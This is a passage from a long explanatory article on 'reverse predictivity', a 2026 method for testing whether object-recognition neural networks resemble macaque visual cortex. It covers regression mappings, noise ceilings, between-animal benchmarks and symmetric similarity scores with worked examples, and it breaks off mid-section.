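# Reverse predictivity: the York University test of whether AI vision models work like the brain

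## What the York University team compared

Reverse predictivity is a test of how closely an artificial neural network, a computer program built from layers of simple units, resembles a brain. Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar of York University in Toronto developed it for networks that recognise objects in images. Their article, "Reverse predictivity for bidirectional comparison of neural networks and biological brains", appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 25 March 2026. Until then, researchers had mostly tested how well a network's internal activity predicts the firing of neurons in a primate that views the same images. Muzellec and Kar also tested how well the neurons' firing predicts the network's activity.

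The networks predicted the activity of macaque monkeys' neurons fairly well, but "the brain cannot equally predict many of the model's internal features", Kar said in York University's press release, *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026). *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026), a follow-up from the University of Toronto, describes the gap between the two directions of prediction as large.

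Muzellec's reason for expecting prediction to work both ways starts from how well one primate brain can predict another's activity. A model that matched the brain should predict a monkey's brain activity, and be predicted by it, roughly as well as a second monkey's brain would. Prediction was symmetric between monkeys but not between monkeys and networks, according to the summary of a February 2026 seminar on Muzellec's *Talks and presentations* page.

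### The visual pathway and IT cortex

When a macaque or a person looks at a picture, signals travel from the retina through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). They then pass through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex, low on the side of the brain. Neuroscientists call the route from V1 to IT the ventral visual stream. According to Kar et al. (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, a primate can identify an object in the centre of its view within a single fixation of about 200 milliseconds.

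IT is the late stage of this route, and damage to it on both sides of the brain impairs object recognition in macaques. Neuroscientists also single it out because object identity is easy to read from its activity. With suitable fixed weights, a weighted sum of the firing rates of many IT neurons separates dogs from chairs, even when the objects change in size, position and background. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* refers to this property when it describes IT as encoding objects "explicitly".

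Earlier work by Tanaka's group found that individual IT cells respond to moderately complex visual features, so a single cell does not stand for a single object. *Object Recognition in Inferotemporal Cortex* (Tanaka, 2017) reported the responses of 674 cells in two monkeys to a fixed set of 1,084 object images. Collecting them took several months because the team could test only one or two cells at a time. Categories showed up only in patterns across the population. Two images of the same kind of thing tended to evoke similar patterns, and images from distant categories evoked different ones. Comparing IT with a machine therefore requires many cells and many images.

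### What an electrode records

Neurons signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses that a nearby electrode picks up as sudden changes in voltage. Muzellec and Kar's abstracts do not describe their electrodes, but Kar et al. detailed the usual method for the 2019 experiment. They implanted ten-by-ten grids of electrodes in the IT cortex of two macaques, with each electrode 1.5 millimetres long and 0.4 millimetres from its neighbours. They counted a spike whenever the voltage dipped by more than three times its standard deviation.

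An electrode in the cortex often picks up several neighbouring neurons at once, and the method does not separate them. The unit of data is therefore the recording site, a place where an electrode measures the firing of one or a few neurons. Papers in this field often use "neuron" to mean a site. Kar et al. kept the 424 of 960 electrodes that responded most clearly to images, distinguished best between them and gave the most repeatable responses.

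To turn spikes into data, researchers count them and average the counts. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* used a data set in which monkeys saw each image 25 to 50 times, for 100 milliseconds each time. The experimenters counted the spikes between 70 and 170 milliseconds after the image appeared, which left time for the signal to reach IT. They then averaged the counts over the repeats because a neuron's response to the same image varies. This gave one number for each image at each of 168 sites.

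### Layers and units

An image network starts from the brightness and colour values of an image's pixels. Each unit in the first layer takes a weighted sum of some of these values and passes it through a simple non-linear function to produce its activation. The units of the next layer do the same with the first layer's activations, and so on up to a final layer with one score for each kind of object the network can name. A researcher can read the exact activation of every unit for any image, which nobody can do for every neuron in a brain.

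During training, an algorithm called backpropagation adjusts the weights a little at a time so that the network makes fewer errors on its task, which for these networks is usually naming the object in a photograph. According to 2025 seminar slides from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, this process uses no brain data. Neuroscientists' finding that the inner layers of such networks predict the activity of neurons was interesting because the networks had not been trained to do this.

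Kar et al. also draw the network's layers in order beside the brain's visual areas, with the earlier layers as approximations of the stages from the retina to V4 and the late layers as an approximation of IT. The match is loose because signals in most of these networks run only forwards, while the visual cortex has dense connections within areas and from later areas back to earlier ones. To compare a network with IT, researchers treat one late layer as IT's counterpart.

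Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Mapping*, an abstract for the annual meeting of the Japan Neuroscience Society, name four networks:

- AlexNet, an older network with eight layers.
- Inception-v3 and ResNet50v2, which are much deeper.
- A Vision Transformer, a newer design that cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others.

Muzellec and Kar found the asymmetry in all four models. If they had found it only in AlexNet, it could have been specific to that older design.

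### One set of images, two tables

A monkey and a network can be compared because both can receive the same images. This produces two tables. According to Muzellec's *Software & Code* page, the network's table has a row for each image and a column for each unit. The neural table has a row for each image and a column for each neuron, plus a third dimension for repeated showings. The network's table lacks this dimension because a trained network normally gives the same activations every time it receives the same image.

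Each column in either table is a response profile, a record of how strongly one neuron or unit responded to every image in the set. Suppose an IT site fires strongly for faces, somewhat for apples and hardly at all for planes. If some combination of the network's columns rises and falls the same way across the same images, the network predicts that site. The comparison needs only matching rows, so nobody has to decide beforehand which unit corresponds to which neuron or know what either responds to.

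With the data in this form, reversing the test only requires swapping the two tables. The team's software, available on the Python Package Index (PyPI) as *Reverse Predictivity*, covers four such comparisons. It predicts monkey from model, model from monkey, one monkey from another, and one model from another. An earlier version of the PyPI page also lists a table of behaviour, with one number per image for how accurately people or monkeys recognised the object in it.

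### The images, the monkeys and the people

The main set consisted of 1,320 images, some natural and some synthetic but made to look natural. According to York University, the images showed ten kinds of object (bears, birds, dogs, elephants, zebras, faces, apples, cars, chairs and planes) against natural, indoor or outdoor backgrounds. The team used a further 300 images of the same objects in other styles, including outlines, drawings, schematic forms and artistic variations. The extra images are useful because a network may do well on photographs for reasons that have little to do with an object's shape.

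The ten objects and the total of 1,320 images are the same as in the 2019 experiment, so the image set may well be the same too, but neither the release nor the team's abstracts confirm this. The 2019 set had 200 photographs and 1,120 computer-generated scenes, each with a three-dimensional model of an object placed at a random size, position and angle on an unrelated background. Kar et al. made the set difficult on purpose, with cluttered backgrounds, partly hidden objects and missing parts. They recorded from 424 sites, while the *Beyond One-Way Mapping* abstract gives 288 sites across the IT cortex of two macaques. That abstract is from 2025, and the counts in the final article may differ.

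Two monkeys is a small sample for most biology but a normal one for this kind of work, which involves brain surgery and months of training and recording for each animal. The study's statistical strength comes from the number of recording sites and images, but any comparison between monkeys has only one pair to draw on.

While the team recorded from them, the macaques worked on 45 object discrimination tasks with two choices each. The number follows from the objects, since ten objects make 45 different pairs. Kar et al. describe how a trial of this type runs:

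1. The monkey fixes its gaze on a dot for 300 milliseconds.
2. The test image appears for 100 milliseconds, and a blank screen follows for another 100.
3. Two plain pictures appear, one of the object that was in the image and one of some other object from the ten.
4. The monkey has up to a second and a half to choose, which it does by looking at one of the two. Human participants click or tap instead.

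Muzellec and Kar also collected choices from 80 people, which let them test whether the network units that resemble IT are also the ones that best predict behaviour. They calculated how hard each image was and report a reliability of 0.89 for these image-by-image scores. Kar et al. calculated this kind of figure in 2019 by randomly splitting each image's trials into two halves, scoring the halves separately and correlating the two sets of scores, with a correction for the halved amount of data. A value of 1 would mean that both halves rank the images identically. At 0.89, the differences in difficulty are mostly real, with a little noise, so it makes sense to test whether a model reproduces them.

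### From preprint to headlines

Muzellec presented the work at the Vision Science Society's conference in June 2025. Muzellec and Kar posted the preprint, *Reverse Predictivity*, on 8 August 2025, when the paper was already under revision at *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The final version appeared in volume 8, pages 474 to 488, and York University issued its press release the same day. Kar, the senior author, holds the Canada Research Chair in Visual Neuroscience. Muzellec, who trained in computer science at the University of Toulouse, is a postdoctoral researcher in Kar's laboratory.

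Wide press coverage, in many languages, began only eight months later, around 21 November 2026. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian technology site, ran the story on 22 November with a headline that said, roughly, that AI is less like the human brain than scientists had thought. The next day, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) published a report in Arabic on how AI and the human brain process visual information differently. A reader who knows the study only from such reports could easily get three things wrong.

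The neurons were all from macaques, and the human participants contributed only their choices in the recognition task. Al Bayan's report refers to the human brain throughout and never mentions monkeys. York's release may have encouraged this, since it refers to "our own brain's visual system" and to primates but never uses the word "macaque". Macaques are a standard substitute for people in research on object recognition, and the two species perform similarly on tasks like these, but applying the macaque results to people is still an inference.

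Muzellec and Kar tested networks that take in pixels, most of which were trained only to sort images into categories. They did not test chatbots, which headlines about "AI" in late 2026 bring to mind. York University says in its release that researchers use similar models to study hearing, language and movement, and that a mismatch there would also be a problem, but the study did not measure any of these.

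Muzellec and Kar gave their shared affiliation at the 2025 conference as York University in Toronto, Canada. Pudhari News' *AI Human Brain Study* (2026), an Indian report in Marathi, instead credits the "University of York", a different institution in the north of England, in its English description.

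## Predicting neurons from a model

Forward predictivity, the usual direction of the test, uses a network's units to predict the responses of a primate's neurons. Many claims that an image network is "brain-like" rest on it. The calculation reduces the two tables of responses to a single percentage for each network, and the result depends on several choices researchers make.

### Choosing a layer and fitting the weights

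To choose the layer that stands for IT, researchers often try every layer and keep the one that predicts best. Kubilius, Schrimpf and colleagues (2019) did this for most of their networks in *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs*. The best layer is usually about where anatomy suggests. *Inconsistencies between human and macaque lesion data* compared one object-recognition network with macaque recordings and found that layers in the first half of the network fitted V4 better and later layers fitted IT better. But the differences between layers can be small. In *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, Ren and Bashivan (2024) studied V4 in three macaques and found that, for many sites, the first layer they tested in the network ResNet50 predicted responses to natural-looking images almost as well as the best layer.

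For each recording site, the researcher then looks for a weighted sum of the layer's units that reproduces the site's responses. This is linear regression. If the layer has p units, the predicted response to an image is:

ŷ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

Here x₁ to xₚ are the units' activations for that image, w₁ to wₚ are the weights, and b is a constant. The weights are the same for every image but differ from site to site. *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) calls the result a "synthetic neuron". The network does not change during this step, so the neural data determine only the weights and the constant.

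Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors. But a layer can have many thousands of units, while the experiment has perhaps a thousand images. The regression can therefore usually reproduce every recorded response exactly, including the noise, and it then predicts responses to new images poorly. To prevent this, researchers regularise the regression, meaning they restrict the weights. Ridge regression adds a penalty that grows with the sum of the squared weights. Kubilius and colleagues used partial least squares, which first combines the units into a few signals (25 in their case) that vary together with the neural responses. Muzellec and Kar say on their software page only that their mappings are linear, without naming the type of regression.

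### Testing on new images

Researchers check that the weights capture more than noise by testing them on images the regression has not used, usually through cross-validation. Kubilius and colleagues divided their 2,560 images into ten parts with a similar mix of objects in each. They fitted the weights on nine parts, predicted the responses to the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on each part once. Muzellec and Kar's software makes 20 cross-validated fits by default.

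Cross-validation tests whether the weights carry over to new images of the same kind, but they can predict much less well on other kinds. Ren and Bashivan fitted weights on pictures of objects against natural backgrounds, then tested them on synthetic patterns with no recognisable object. The correlation between predicted and recorded responses was above 0.6 at 85% of V4 sites for held-out object pictures, but at only 38% for the synthetic patterns.

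### From a correlation to explained variance

The next step is to correlate the predicted and recorded responses across the test images, which gives a number r for each site. Even a perfect model would not reach r = 1, because averaging over repeated showings removes only part of the noise in a neuron's responses. The highest correlation that a perfect model could reach is the noise ceiling. Maier, Gruaz and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores*, give it as:

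highest possible r = √( S / (S + N/n) )

S, the signal variance, is how much the neuron's noise-free response varies from image to image. N, the noise variance, is how much its response varies between showings of the same image, and n is the number of showings. More showings shrink N/n and bring the ceiling closer to 1.

Nobody can observe the noise-free response, so researchers have to estimate the ceiling. They often use the same split-half method as for the image-difficulty scores, this time with a neuron's average responses. The Spearman–Brown formula then corrects the correlation between the halves, c, for the halved number of showings:

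ρ = 2c / (1 + c)

The result, ρ, is the reliability of the full average. It estimates the fraction S / (S + N/n), so the ceiling on r is the square root of ρ. Dividing r by this ceiling and squaring the result gives the explained variance (EV):

EV = 100% × (r / √ρ)² = 100% × r² / ρ

Suppose that a neuron's noise variance is ten times its signal variance and that the monkey sees each image 40 times. The averages over each half of the trials then correlate at about 0.67, and the Spearman–Brown formula raises this to a reliability of 0.8. If the network's predictions correlate with the recorded responses at 0.63, the squared correlation is 0.4. Dividing by 0.8 gives an explained variance of 50%, which means the network captured half of the variation that any model could have captured.

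According to Maier and colleagues, researchers often leave out the square root when they report a correlation instead of explained variance. In the example, the correct normalised correlation is 0.63 divided by 0.89, or about 0.70. Leaving out the square root gives 0.79, which makes the model look better than it is.

Some researchers also correct for noise in the mapping's weights. The weights are fitted to noisy responses, so two halves of the data produce slightly different weights and predictions. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, fit the mapping once on each half and correlate the two sets of predictions. They then divide r by the square root of the product of this correlation and the neuron's own reliability. The extra correction matters most when the predictor is itself noisy, as when one monkey's neurons predict another's.

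All these corrections become unstable for unreliable sites because they divide by a number close to zero. Ren and Bashivan therefore kept only sites with an internal consistency above 0.7. Muzellec's *Software & Code* page lists reliability and noise ceiling estimation as part of the team's analysis code, but does not give the formula.

The last step is to summarise the results across sites, usually with the median, which a few extreme sites cannot distort. This summary value is the network's forward score.

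### How the score became a standard

Yamins and colleagues made this score prominent in 2014. They recorded from 168 IT sites while two macaques viewed 5,760 images of objects in eight categories, and tested thousands of small networks on the same images. Networks that were better at naming an object's category also tended to predict IT better. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.55 among networks with random settings and 0.78 among networks optimised for recognition. The best of the networks optimised for recognition predicted IT as well as networks optimised directly to predict it.

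Yamins and colleagues then built a larger network that matched people's accuracy on these images. Its top layer explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every image predicted IT significantly less well, so the network had captured more about IT than category labels alone could.

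Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, turned the method into a public ranking of networks. Kohitij Kar was one of the authors. Their premise was that the networks most similar to the brain in function will contain the mechanisms most like the brain's. The 2019 version of Brain-Score averaged four results:

- how well the network predicted V4 sites,
- how well it predicted IT sites,
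- how closely its errors matched people's errors, image by image,
- how well it reproduced the time at which the identity of the object became readable from IT.

Brain-Score's neural results in that version were median correlations that had not been squared. A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to about 50% of variance explained, so readers comparing scores from different papers have to check which measure each paper reports.

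Muzellec and Kar put the forward score of good models at about 50% of variance explained. At a typical IT site, a weighted sum of the network's units accounts for about half of the repeatable differences between responses to different images. The other half is also repeatable, so it reflects something about the images that the weighted sum misses. Yamins and colleagues suggested that much of it may not matter for recognising objects. When they compared images by the pattern of activity across all sites, their model's patterns were almost as similar to IT's as the noise allowed.

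A score near 50% also depends on when experimenters count the spikes. *Dynamic Object Processing in Macaque IT Cortex*, a conference abstract about moving stimuli, reports that networks explained about 51% of the variance in IT responses between 70 and 170 milliseconds, but only about 19% between 470 and 570 milliseconds. In the 2019 experiment, Kar and colleagues found a similar drop much earlier, to below 20% between 150 and 200 milliseconds after a still image appeared. The usual score therefore applies better to the first wave of activity in IT than to later activity.

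The 2014 and 2025 scores are close, even though image networks improved a lot in between. They come from different recordings and possibly different corrections, so the comparison is only rough. Still, the similarity fits the account of Feather and colleagues, who write that scores in several areas of research have levelled off or even fallen. Maier and colleagues describe a steady rise over the past five years, but they cover a wider field, including hearing, language and brain imaging.

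### Two ceilings

The noise ceiling is the highest score a model could reach by predicting everything repeatable about a neuron's response. It can be set too low if the response changes systematically between showings, for example because an image becomes familiar. Maier and colleagues showed that the split-half method then treats some of the real signal as noise. They propose reporting a range, from the uncorrected score to the corrected one. They tested their analysis on human brain imaging and scalp electrical recordings, not on recordings from electrodes in the cortex, but the formulas apply to any repeated recording. The error shrinks with more showings, so it should be modest in experiments with dozens of showings per image.

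Researchers get a second ceiling by fitting the same kind of regression from one monkey's IT sites to another's and applying the same noise correction. This ceiling is usually lower than the noise ceiling, partly because individual brains differ and partly because each experiment records only a small sample of neurons. Muzellec and Kar call this comparison a "biological upper bound" on their software page.

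How good a model looks depends on which ceiling it is compared with. Suppose a network explains 54% of a site's repeatable variance and another monkey's neurons explain 60%. The network falls far short of the noise ceiling but explains 90% as much as the other monkey's neurons do. According to Feather and colleagues, papers often put the between-animal figure in their supplements and present the whole gap to the noise ceiling as room for better models.

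### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Feather and colleagues propose using the between-animal comparison as the standard of success. A machine passes Alan Turing's original test if its behaviour can't be distinguished from a person's. Their NeuroAI Turing Test also requires that a model's internal activity differ from an animal's by no more than one animal's differs from another's.

A researcher chooses a measure of similarity, such as the noise-corrected forward score, and calculates it for every pair of animals, then for the model paired with each animal. The researcher compares the two sets of results with a statistical test. The model passes if the sets do not differ significantly and the model's results are not systematically worse. A model of the whole organism must also match behaviour, but researchers can apply the internal comparison to a single brain area such as IT.

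Feather and colleagues estimate that current models' predictions reach about 90% of the between-animal level on a classic set of macaque IT recordings. They conclude that models have more or less saturated this dataset and that the field should move to harder ones. Models also reach nearly 90% in the mouse visual cortex, but they remain far below the between-animal level in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex and clearly below it in human hearing.

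The 90% figure is weaker evidence of a match than it sounds, because poor data make the test easier to pass. When researchers record few neurons, one animal predicts another less well, which lowers the target for the model. The model also has an advantage because the regression can draw on thousands of its noise-free units, compared with perhaps one or two hundred noisy sites in a monkey. Feather and colleagues accept that the measured between-animal level is a lower bound on the true one. They regard this as a fault of the datasets, which researchers could reduce if they recorded more neurons, used more images and repeated each image more often.

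The statistical rule is also lenient in small studies. A model passes if the test finds no significant difference, and two monkeys provide only one pair to compare against, so almost no model could fail.

Feather and colleagues also respond to the worry that researchers will tune their models to the score until it becomes meaningless. They argue that this has not happened, since scores have stalled and simple adjustments have not produced perfect matches. The largest gains came from real advances in AI, such as deeper networks and better training methods. This is a fair reply, but even without such tuning, the score can still miss an important difference between a network and a brain.

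### What the regression can ignore

The forward score has one entry for each recording site and none for the network's units. A unit affects the score only by helping to predict some neuron, and the regression can give unhelpful units weights near zero.

A layer might have 1,000 units, of which 100 vary across the images much as IT neurons do and 900 respond to fine textures that no IT neuron responds to. The regression would rely mainly on the 100. A second network with only those 100 units would therefore get almost the same score, even though nine tenths of the first network's layer has no counterpart in IT. In practice, the extra units make predictions for new images slightly worse, because with a limited number of images some of them will match a neuron's responses by chance, but regularisation keeps this effect small.

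The regression can also cancel out signals that don't help predict the neuron. Suppose unit A's activation is the sum of an IT-like signal and a texture signal, while unit B carries only the texture signal. Subtracting B from A leaves the IT-like signal, so the two units together predict the neuron perfectly. Yet neither unit alone behaves like the neuron, and B shares no signal with it.

This freedom helps explain why very different networks can all score well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) reports that a varied set of networks predicted activity in human IT, though trained networks accounted for 57% more of the explainable variance than untrained ones. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity and functional specialization*, a study of human brain scans, notes that many networks are consistent with brain activity and that predictive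 accuracy often reveals little about how the brain represents images.

Ren and Bashivan found direct evidence that models with similar scores can make different mistakes in predicting the same neuron. For each V4 site, they chose five sets of predictions, from different layers or networks, with scores within 2% of one another, and correlated the predictions image by image. Some pairs agreed closely, but others did not.

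The NeuroAI Turing Test has the same blind spot when it uses the forward score. Both of its comparisons then predict an animal's neurons, and neither checks whether the model contains anything extra. The test's definition doesn't specify a measure, so a researcher could instead use reverse predictivity, which does check this by using regression to predict the model's units from neurons.

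## Predicting a model from neurons

Reverse predictivity measures how much of a model unit's variation across images can be predicted from a weighted sum of recorded neural responses. Because the units are the targets, each one in the layer gets its own score, and a unit with no counterpart in the recordings scores low. In the forward direction, the regression could leave such a unit out.

### One regression for each unit

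The calculation mirrors the forward one. If the experimenters recorded from k sites, the predicted activation of a unit for an image is:

x̂ = b + v₁y₁ + v₂y₂ + … + vₖyₖ

Here y₁ to yₖ are the sites' responses to that image, and each unit has its own weights v₁ to vₖ and constant b. As before, the score comes from images left out when fitting the regression.

To run the test with Muzellec and Kar's software, a user supplies the network's table, the neural table with its repeated showings, and a folder for the results. The program saves the explained variances to a file. In version 0.1.8 the default method is ridge regression. The user can instead choose ordinary linear regression, partial least squares, lasso, or elastic net. The last two set many of the weights to exactly zero.

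These are the settings of a general-purpose package, and the article's analysis may have used others. According to *Software & Code*, a separate repository contains code to reproduce the article's results, including an analysis of how predictivity changes after an image appears. According to PyPI, the package was first released in December 2025, and version 0.1.8 was released on 20 March 2026, five days before the article.

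The package runs the same kind of regression for all four comparisons:

| Comparison | Predictors | Targets | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to monkey (forward) | Units | Recording sites | The model captures most of what the recorded neurons do |
| Monkey to model (reverse) | Recording sites | Units | The recorded neurons capture most of what the model does |
| Monkey to monkey | Sites in monkey A | Sites in monkey B | The two animals' neurons respond in related ways |
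| Model to model | Units in model A | Units in model B | Model A captures most of what model B does |

Swapping the predictors and targets changes the regression problem. In the forward direction, thousands of units may be available to predict each site, so the main danger is overfitting. In the reverse direction, a few hundred sites have to predict thousands of units. This lowers the risk of overfitting but limits the range of possible predictions. With 288 sites, every prediction is a mixture of the same 288 response profiles, however many units the layer has.

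The number of sites therefore matters, and the software lets the user limit it by setting a maximum number of neurons. Each of the 20 cross-validated fits then draws a different random sample of that size. With this option, users can compare two monkeys with different numbers of working electrodes, or check how much the score would rise with more recordings. The documentation lists the option for the two comparisons that predict from a monkey's neurons, but lists no equivalent for limiting the model units in the forward direction. By default, then, the forward direction predicts from a whole layer of units, which provides far more predictors than the recorded sites do.

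### Noise on the other side

Another difference is that the noise is now in the predictors, because the targets are a network's activations, which have no noise to correct for. Suppose a neuron carries exactly the same signal as a unit, and its averaged responses have a reliability of 0.8. The neuron can then explain at most 80% of the unit's variance. Four such neurons with independent noise would explain about 94%, because the regression can average out some of their noise.

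Muzellec had to deal with this when adding the measure to Brain-Score, the public ranking of networks. *Add ReversePredictivity (muzellec2026) benchmark* (S4b1n3, 2026), the note Muzellec posted with the code under a user name, explains that the ceiling comes from the consistency of the predictors instead of the targets. Brain-Score's code estimates each site's consistency with the split-half method, takes the median across sites and averages the result over ten random splits. On an older set of macaque recordings with 2,560 images, the ceiling was 0.88.

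This ceiling reflects the noise in a typical single site, but a prediction that pools many sites can be less noisy than any one of them. In the example with four neurons, dividing 94% by the single-neuron reliability of 0.8 would give an impossible 118%. Feather and colleagues' method would avoid this because it measures the noise in the prediction itself, by comparing predictions fitted on separate halves of the data. But with a ceiling as high as 0.88, the choice of method can't turn a poor score into a good one. Muzellec's test run with AlexNet gave about 0.10 on a scale where 1 is the ceiling.

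### A worked example

Let a, b and c be three features of an image that vary independently and by the same amount. They could be roundness, size and fineness of texture. Suppose the experimenters recorded two neurons and the network's layer has four units, all free of noise:

- Neuron 1 carries a, and neuron 2 carries b.
- Unit 1 carries a, unit 2 carries b, unit 3 carries a + b, and unit 4 carries c.

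In the forward direction, unit 1 perfectly predicts neuron 1 and unit 2 does the same for neuron 2, so the forward score is 100%. Units 3 and 4 contribute nothing to it.

In the reverse direction, neuron 1 predicts unit 1, neuron 2 predicts unit 2, and the sum of the two neurons predicts unit 3, so all three units score 100%. Neither neuron carries information about c, so the best available prediction for unit 4 is its average activation, which explains 0% of its variance. The mean of the four scores is 75%, but the median is 100%.

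A researcher who reported medians would therefore find a perfect match, 100% in both directions, even though a quarter of the layer's units are unrelated to the recorded neurons. A mismatch that affects fewer than half of the units doesn't change the median. If the layer had three more copies of unit 4, most of its units would be unpredictable, and the median would drop from 100% to 0%, while the mean would fall from 75% to 43%.

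The mean has weaknesses too. A score of 75% could equally come from the neurons predicting each of four units at 75%. The mean also depends on how often the layer repeats a feature. Six extra copies of unit 1 would raise it to 90%, even though the neurons would predict no additional features. Kostousov and colleagues average over all units, while forward scores are usually medians over sites. The whole distribution is more informative than either summary, and the package's documentation suggests plotting the forward and reverse scores as two histograms on the same axes.

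A unit can score 100% without having a matching neuron. Unit 3 does, although each neuron alone explains only half of its variance. Intermediate scores also need careful interpretation. A unit that carried a + c would score 50%, because the neurons could predict only half of its variance.

A score of 0% could also mean that the electrodes missed the neurons that carry c, or that the neurons carry c in a form that no weighted sum can extract. The example assumes that neither is true, but researchers have to rule out both in a real experiment before they can conclude that unit 4 carries information the brain lacks.

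### One index for both directions

Researchers who want to rank models need a single number. Kostousov and colleagues use an index that they credit to Muzellec and Kar, the harmonic mean of the forward score F and the reverse score R:

index = 2FR / (F + R)

With the means from the example, F is 100% and R is 75%, so the index is 15,000 / 175, or 85.7%. The ordinary average would be 87.5%. Machine-learning researchers use the same formula, called the F1 score, to combine two kinds of accuracy in a classifier.

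The index penalises imbalance because it always equals the ordinary average minus a term that grows with the gap between the scores:

index = (F + R)/2 − (F − R)² / 2(F + R)

A model that scores 50% in both directions has an index of 50%, while one that scores 90% forward and 10% reverse has the same average but an index of only 18%. The index is always less than twice the lower score. If a model's reverse score is 12%, even a perfect forward score would give it an index of only about 21%, so a developer who wants a better index has to improve the weaker score.

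When Kostousov and colleagues changed how a network was trained, for example, its reverse score rose from 12% to 29%. Its forward score fell, but the index still rose from about 20% to 31%.

The penalty reflects a judgement that a good model should do well in both directions. Someone who only wants to predict neurons, for instance to design images that activate a particular site, has no reason to accept it. Any problems with F and R also carry over to the index. With medians instead of means, the example would score 100%. Because F and R are interchangeable in the formula, the index alone doesn't show which direction is weaker.

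### Symmetric similarity scores

Neuroscientists already had methods for comparing two systems whose result doesn't depend on which system comes first. In representational similarity analysis (RSA), a researcher calculates how differently the neurons respond to the two images in every possible pair, does the same for the network's units, and correlates the two lists of differences. A high correlation means that images that evoke similar activity in the neurons also tend to evoke similar activity in the network.

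Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a closely related score that *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith and colleagues, 2019) proposed for comparing networks with one another. *System identification of neural systems* (2023), which tests whether such scores can identify the right model, gives the linear version as:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

X is the neural table and Y is the network's table, both with their column averages subtracted. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator adds up the squared covariances between every neuron and every unit, and the denominator scales the result to lie between 0 and 1. Neither basic RSA nor CKA fits any weights.

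In the example with a, b and c, if each feature has a variance of 1, the squared covariances between neurons and units add up to 4. The denominator is √2 × √11, so CKA is 4/√22, or about 0.85. Exchanging X and Y doesn't change the score, so it would also be 0.85 if the brain had the four response profiles and the network only two, even though the brain would then contain something extra. A forward and a reverse score can distinguish these two cases.

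CKA also gives more weight to units whose responses vary more, whereas reverse predictivity counts every unit equally. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) describes CKA as a comparison between the main directions of variation in the two systems, in which directions with more variance count for more. If unit 4 responded three times as strongly to c, CKA would drop from 0.85 to 0.30, but the reverse scores would still be 100, 100, 100 and 0, because explained variance is relative to each unit's own variation.

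Removing unit 4 would bring both predictive scores to 100%, but CKA would rise only to 0.89. The network would still represent a + b more strongly than the neurons do, and CKA has no fitted weights to adjust for that. Whether this difference should count against a model depends on what the model is for.

In their 2025 conference abstract, Muzellec and Kar used CKA alongside regression. CKA values were higher for the tenth of units that neurons predicted best than for the units as a whole, and lower for the tenth they predicted worst. The ranking of units therefore does not depend entirely on the regression.

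### Earlier predictions from brain activity

Researchers who decode brain activity had been predicting network units for years before Muzellec's talk *Reverse Predictivity at CIAN Postdoctoral Seminar*. Many of them wanted to reconstruct the picture a person was looking at, so they predicted a network's activations from a brain scan, then searched for an image that would produce those activations. Muzellec therefore overstates the case in the talk's summary by writing that comparisons between models and brains "have only followed a one-way approach".

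Reverse predictivity stops after the first of these steps, without producing a picture. A reconstruction is good if it resembles the original image, and it can look convincing even when the predictions cover only some of the units, especially if the software fills in details from what it has learned about typical photographs. Reverse predictivity instead measures how well the units themselves can be predicted, including those that are useless for reconstruction.

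One decoding study, *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* (Horikawa, Aoki and colleagues, 2019), did score units individually. The researchers scanned five people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood flow. They fitted a separate linear regression for each unit in two networks, AlexNet and VGG19, using 1,200 images. They tested the regressions by predicting the units' activations for 50 images not used in the fitting, each of which the participants had seen 35 times. A unit's "decodability" was the correlation between its predicted and actual activations.

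Decodability varied considerably between units, and units that were easy to predict from one person's brain also tended to be easy to predict from another's. Horikawa and colleagues took this as a sign of systematic differences between the networks and human vision. Their measure is essentially reverse predictivity, except that it uses correlation instead of explained variance. Muzellec and Kar's contribution was to apply the idea to recordings from neurons, compare it with the forward score and use a second monkey as the standard for both.

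Nonaka, Majima and colleagues (2021), in *Brain hierarchy score*, predicted in both directions for 29 networks, again with human fMRI, to test whether a network's layers follow the order of the brain's visual areas. For each unit, they found which of five areas predicted it best, and correlated that area's rank with the rank of the unit's layer. They then did the same for each brain measurement, using the layer that predicted it best, and averaged the two correlations to get the score. AlexNet scored 0.42 and the much deeper ResNet-152-v2 only 0.14, while predictions from one person's brain to another's gave 0.59. Across the 29 networks, those that recognized objects better tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.73).

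Although it uses predictions in both directions, this score can't detect the mismatch that interests Muzellec and Kar, because it records which area predicts a unit best but not how well. Nonaka and colleagues also excluded units that no area predicted well, which are the units reverse predictivity is designed to find. They did this to make the score more sensitive to the order of the layers.

Two more recent papers also fit mappings in both directions, from model to brain and from brain to model: *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025), by Thobani and colleagues, and *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026). Like Nonaka and colleagues, the 2026 paper finds that AlexNet matches the order of brain areas more clearly than newer designs do.

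### Driving a network with brain activity

A stricter test is to put the predicted activations back into the network and check whether it can still recognize objects. Sexton and Love (2022), in *Reassessing hierarchical correspondences between brain and deep networks through direct interface*, argued that a layer corresponds to a brain area only if activity from that area can substitute for the layer's own. If a monkey looks at a car, translating its V4 activity into activations of the matching layer should make the network output "car" without receiving any image.

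They tested this on VGG-16, a network with 16 layers of weights that they had trained to classify photographs:

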